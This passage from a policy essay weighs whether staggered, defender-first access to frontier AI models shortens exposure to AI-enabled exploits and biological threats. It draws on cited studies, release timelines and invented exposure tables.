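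The advice to improve security is sound whether or not restriction works. But Uren is too quick to conclude that, because a capability will spread, delaying it is pointless. GLM-5.3's weights were still 60 days from release, and no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

More importantly, the argument applies to only one level of capability at a time. By the time everyone can run today's best model, closed developers will probably have a better one, as the performance effect implies. AISI's December comparison is consistent with this, since open-weight models had become much more capable without clearly catching up to the best closed models. A restriction on Mythos Preview's successor can therefore still matter after the restriction on Mythos Preview becomes moot.

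Running costs may also prevent some attackers from using a published model. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guessed that serving a model of Mythos's size would take about 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. That would stop most people from running one privately, but they could still pay a host by the token.

The same article defended open models but called a delay of 6 to 18 months before they match closed ones "a total blessing". Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) wrote in *Beyond Glasswing* in June that past trends suggested a delay of about eight months. For building exploits, the delay after Mythos Preview turned out to be 140 days, or less than five months. Defenders who planned around either estimate would have run out of time before finishing their work.

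### Time to act

Defenders who get early access to a frontier developer's model still have to fix the flaws they find with it. Aspen Digital, part of the US policy organization the Aspen Institute, concludes that the new models of 2026 sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Glasswing's open-source results support this.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare an unused buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them. As a result, many people died when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon fear that hospitals, water utilities and ports could be similarly unprepared when the buffer ends, because they often lack the staff to use an advanced model even if someone gives them one.

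Mozilla's April fixes are the best reply, since they show that a well-staffed defender can use a few months well. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help defenders with fewer staff, starting with lifeline services and widely shared software. Governments would fund tools that fit how a hospital or utility works, and send engineers to install them. This would raise μ in Commey's formula, and in the invented example, raising μ helped far more than extending the period of exclusive access.

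Another reply is that releasing a model to everyone at once can favor attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender over the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. A better model speeds up most of the attacker's steps, but it doesn't make users install fixes any faster.

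When the attacker and defender both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency in the model rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed with Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the capability gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share.

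Their evidence for particular numbers is weak. They had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate how often each AI model would succeed at each step. They also assume that the attacker can't get the new model, or a substitute for it, until the developer releases it. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best period of exclusive access with two flaws was 24 weeks (168 days). In reality, Anthropic couldn't choose when its head start on exploits ended, because Z.ai ended it after 140 days.

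### Lasting protection

Fixing one line of code protects only that line, so GLM-5.3 could still break into Firefox after Mozilla's fixes. A safer browser design or faster updates also help against the next model.

Biological threats are harder to prepare for during a delay, because some defenses take much longer to put in place than any lag lasts. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that defending against a new biological threat takes years even in the best case, whereas an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might move quickly. He was disputing an open letter in which technology companies argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. If Amodei is right, a delay of five months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. It may be long enough to tighten the screening of DNA orders, which also protects against misuse of later models.

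### When repeated delays add up

Suppose defenders need six months with a new model to remove the dangers it creates, and count the months in which attackers have the capability and defenders haven't finished. This invented example shows four cases:

| Case | Defenders get the model | Attackers get the model | Defenders finish | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets it at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 |
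| Defenders get it first | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 |
| Everyone waits | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 11 | 6 |
| Attackers find a substitute first | Month 5 | Month 2 | Month 11 | 9 |

Giving defenders the model first shortens exposure by five months. Making everyone wait only postpones the same six months of exposure, although defenders could use the wait for preparations that don't require the model. If attackers find a substitute while defenders are still waiting, the restriction leads to a worse outcome than immediate release.

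The last case is plausible. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told the White House on June 12 about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both products because the rule was too complex to comply with. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. It was weaker than the withdrawn models, so attackers hadn't gained a full substitute, but the restriction held back defenders for a time.

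Suppose a new capability appears every six months and defenders always get it five months before attackers. After two years and four capabilities, attackers are still five months behind, but defenders have avoided 20 months of exposure in total. Repeated delays add up this way provided that each capability creates new dangers and that defenders finish their work.

If a new capability appears every three months instead, the same defenders fall behind, because they still need six months to deal with each one. Exposure to the four capabilities lasts one, four, seven and ten months, compared with six, nine, twelve and fifteen without the head start. The restriction still cuts total exposure by 20 months, but exposure grows longer with every release. Open-source maintainers were in a similar position in 2026, when Anthropic's reports arrived about ten times as fast as the maintainers' patches.

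Landolt and colleagues calculated the best period of exclusive access for four successive moves from one closed model to a better one, with a single flaw at stake:

| Move | Median best period | Fall in attack frequency compared with public release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 12 weeks | 23% |

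The benefit was smallest for the smallest improvement. We can't add these percentages, because each calculation starts with an undiscovered flaw and carries over no progress from the previous one. The periods can also overlap. Mythos Preview came out less than nine weeks after Opus 4.6, so an 11-week period for Opus 4.6 would not yet have ended. A developer that followed this policy at the pace of early 2026 would nearly always have had some model reserved for defenders.

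The benefit of a delay stops recurring if closed models reach a capability ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders could still run more copies of a model than anyone else, but they would no longer reach new capabilities first. The outcome then depends on whether the capability favors attack or defense. In software, a ceiling might favor defenders, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a good enough model might find nearly all the serious ones before release. There is less reason to expect a ceiling to favor defenders in biology.

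The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo a strategy that relies on keeping models scarce. It accepts that short restrictions may help defenders prepare, but estimates that they provide a few months at most. If the lag fell from five months to one, defenders would keep the repairs and safer designs they had already finished, but would have only a one-month head start in every later round.
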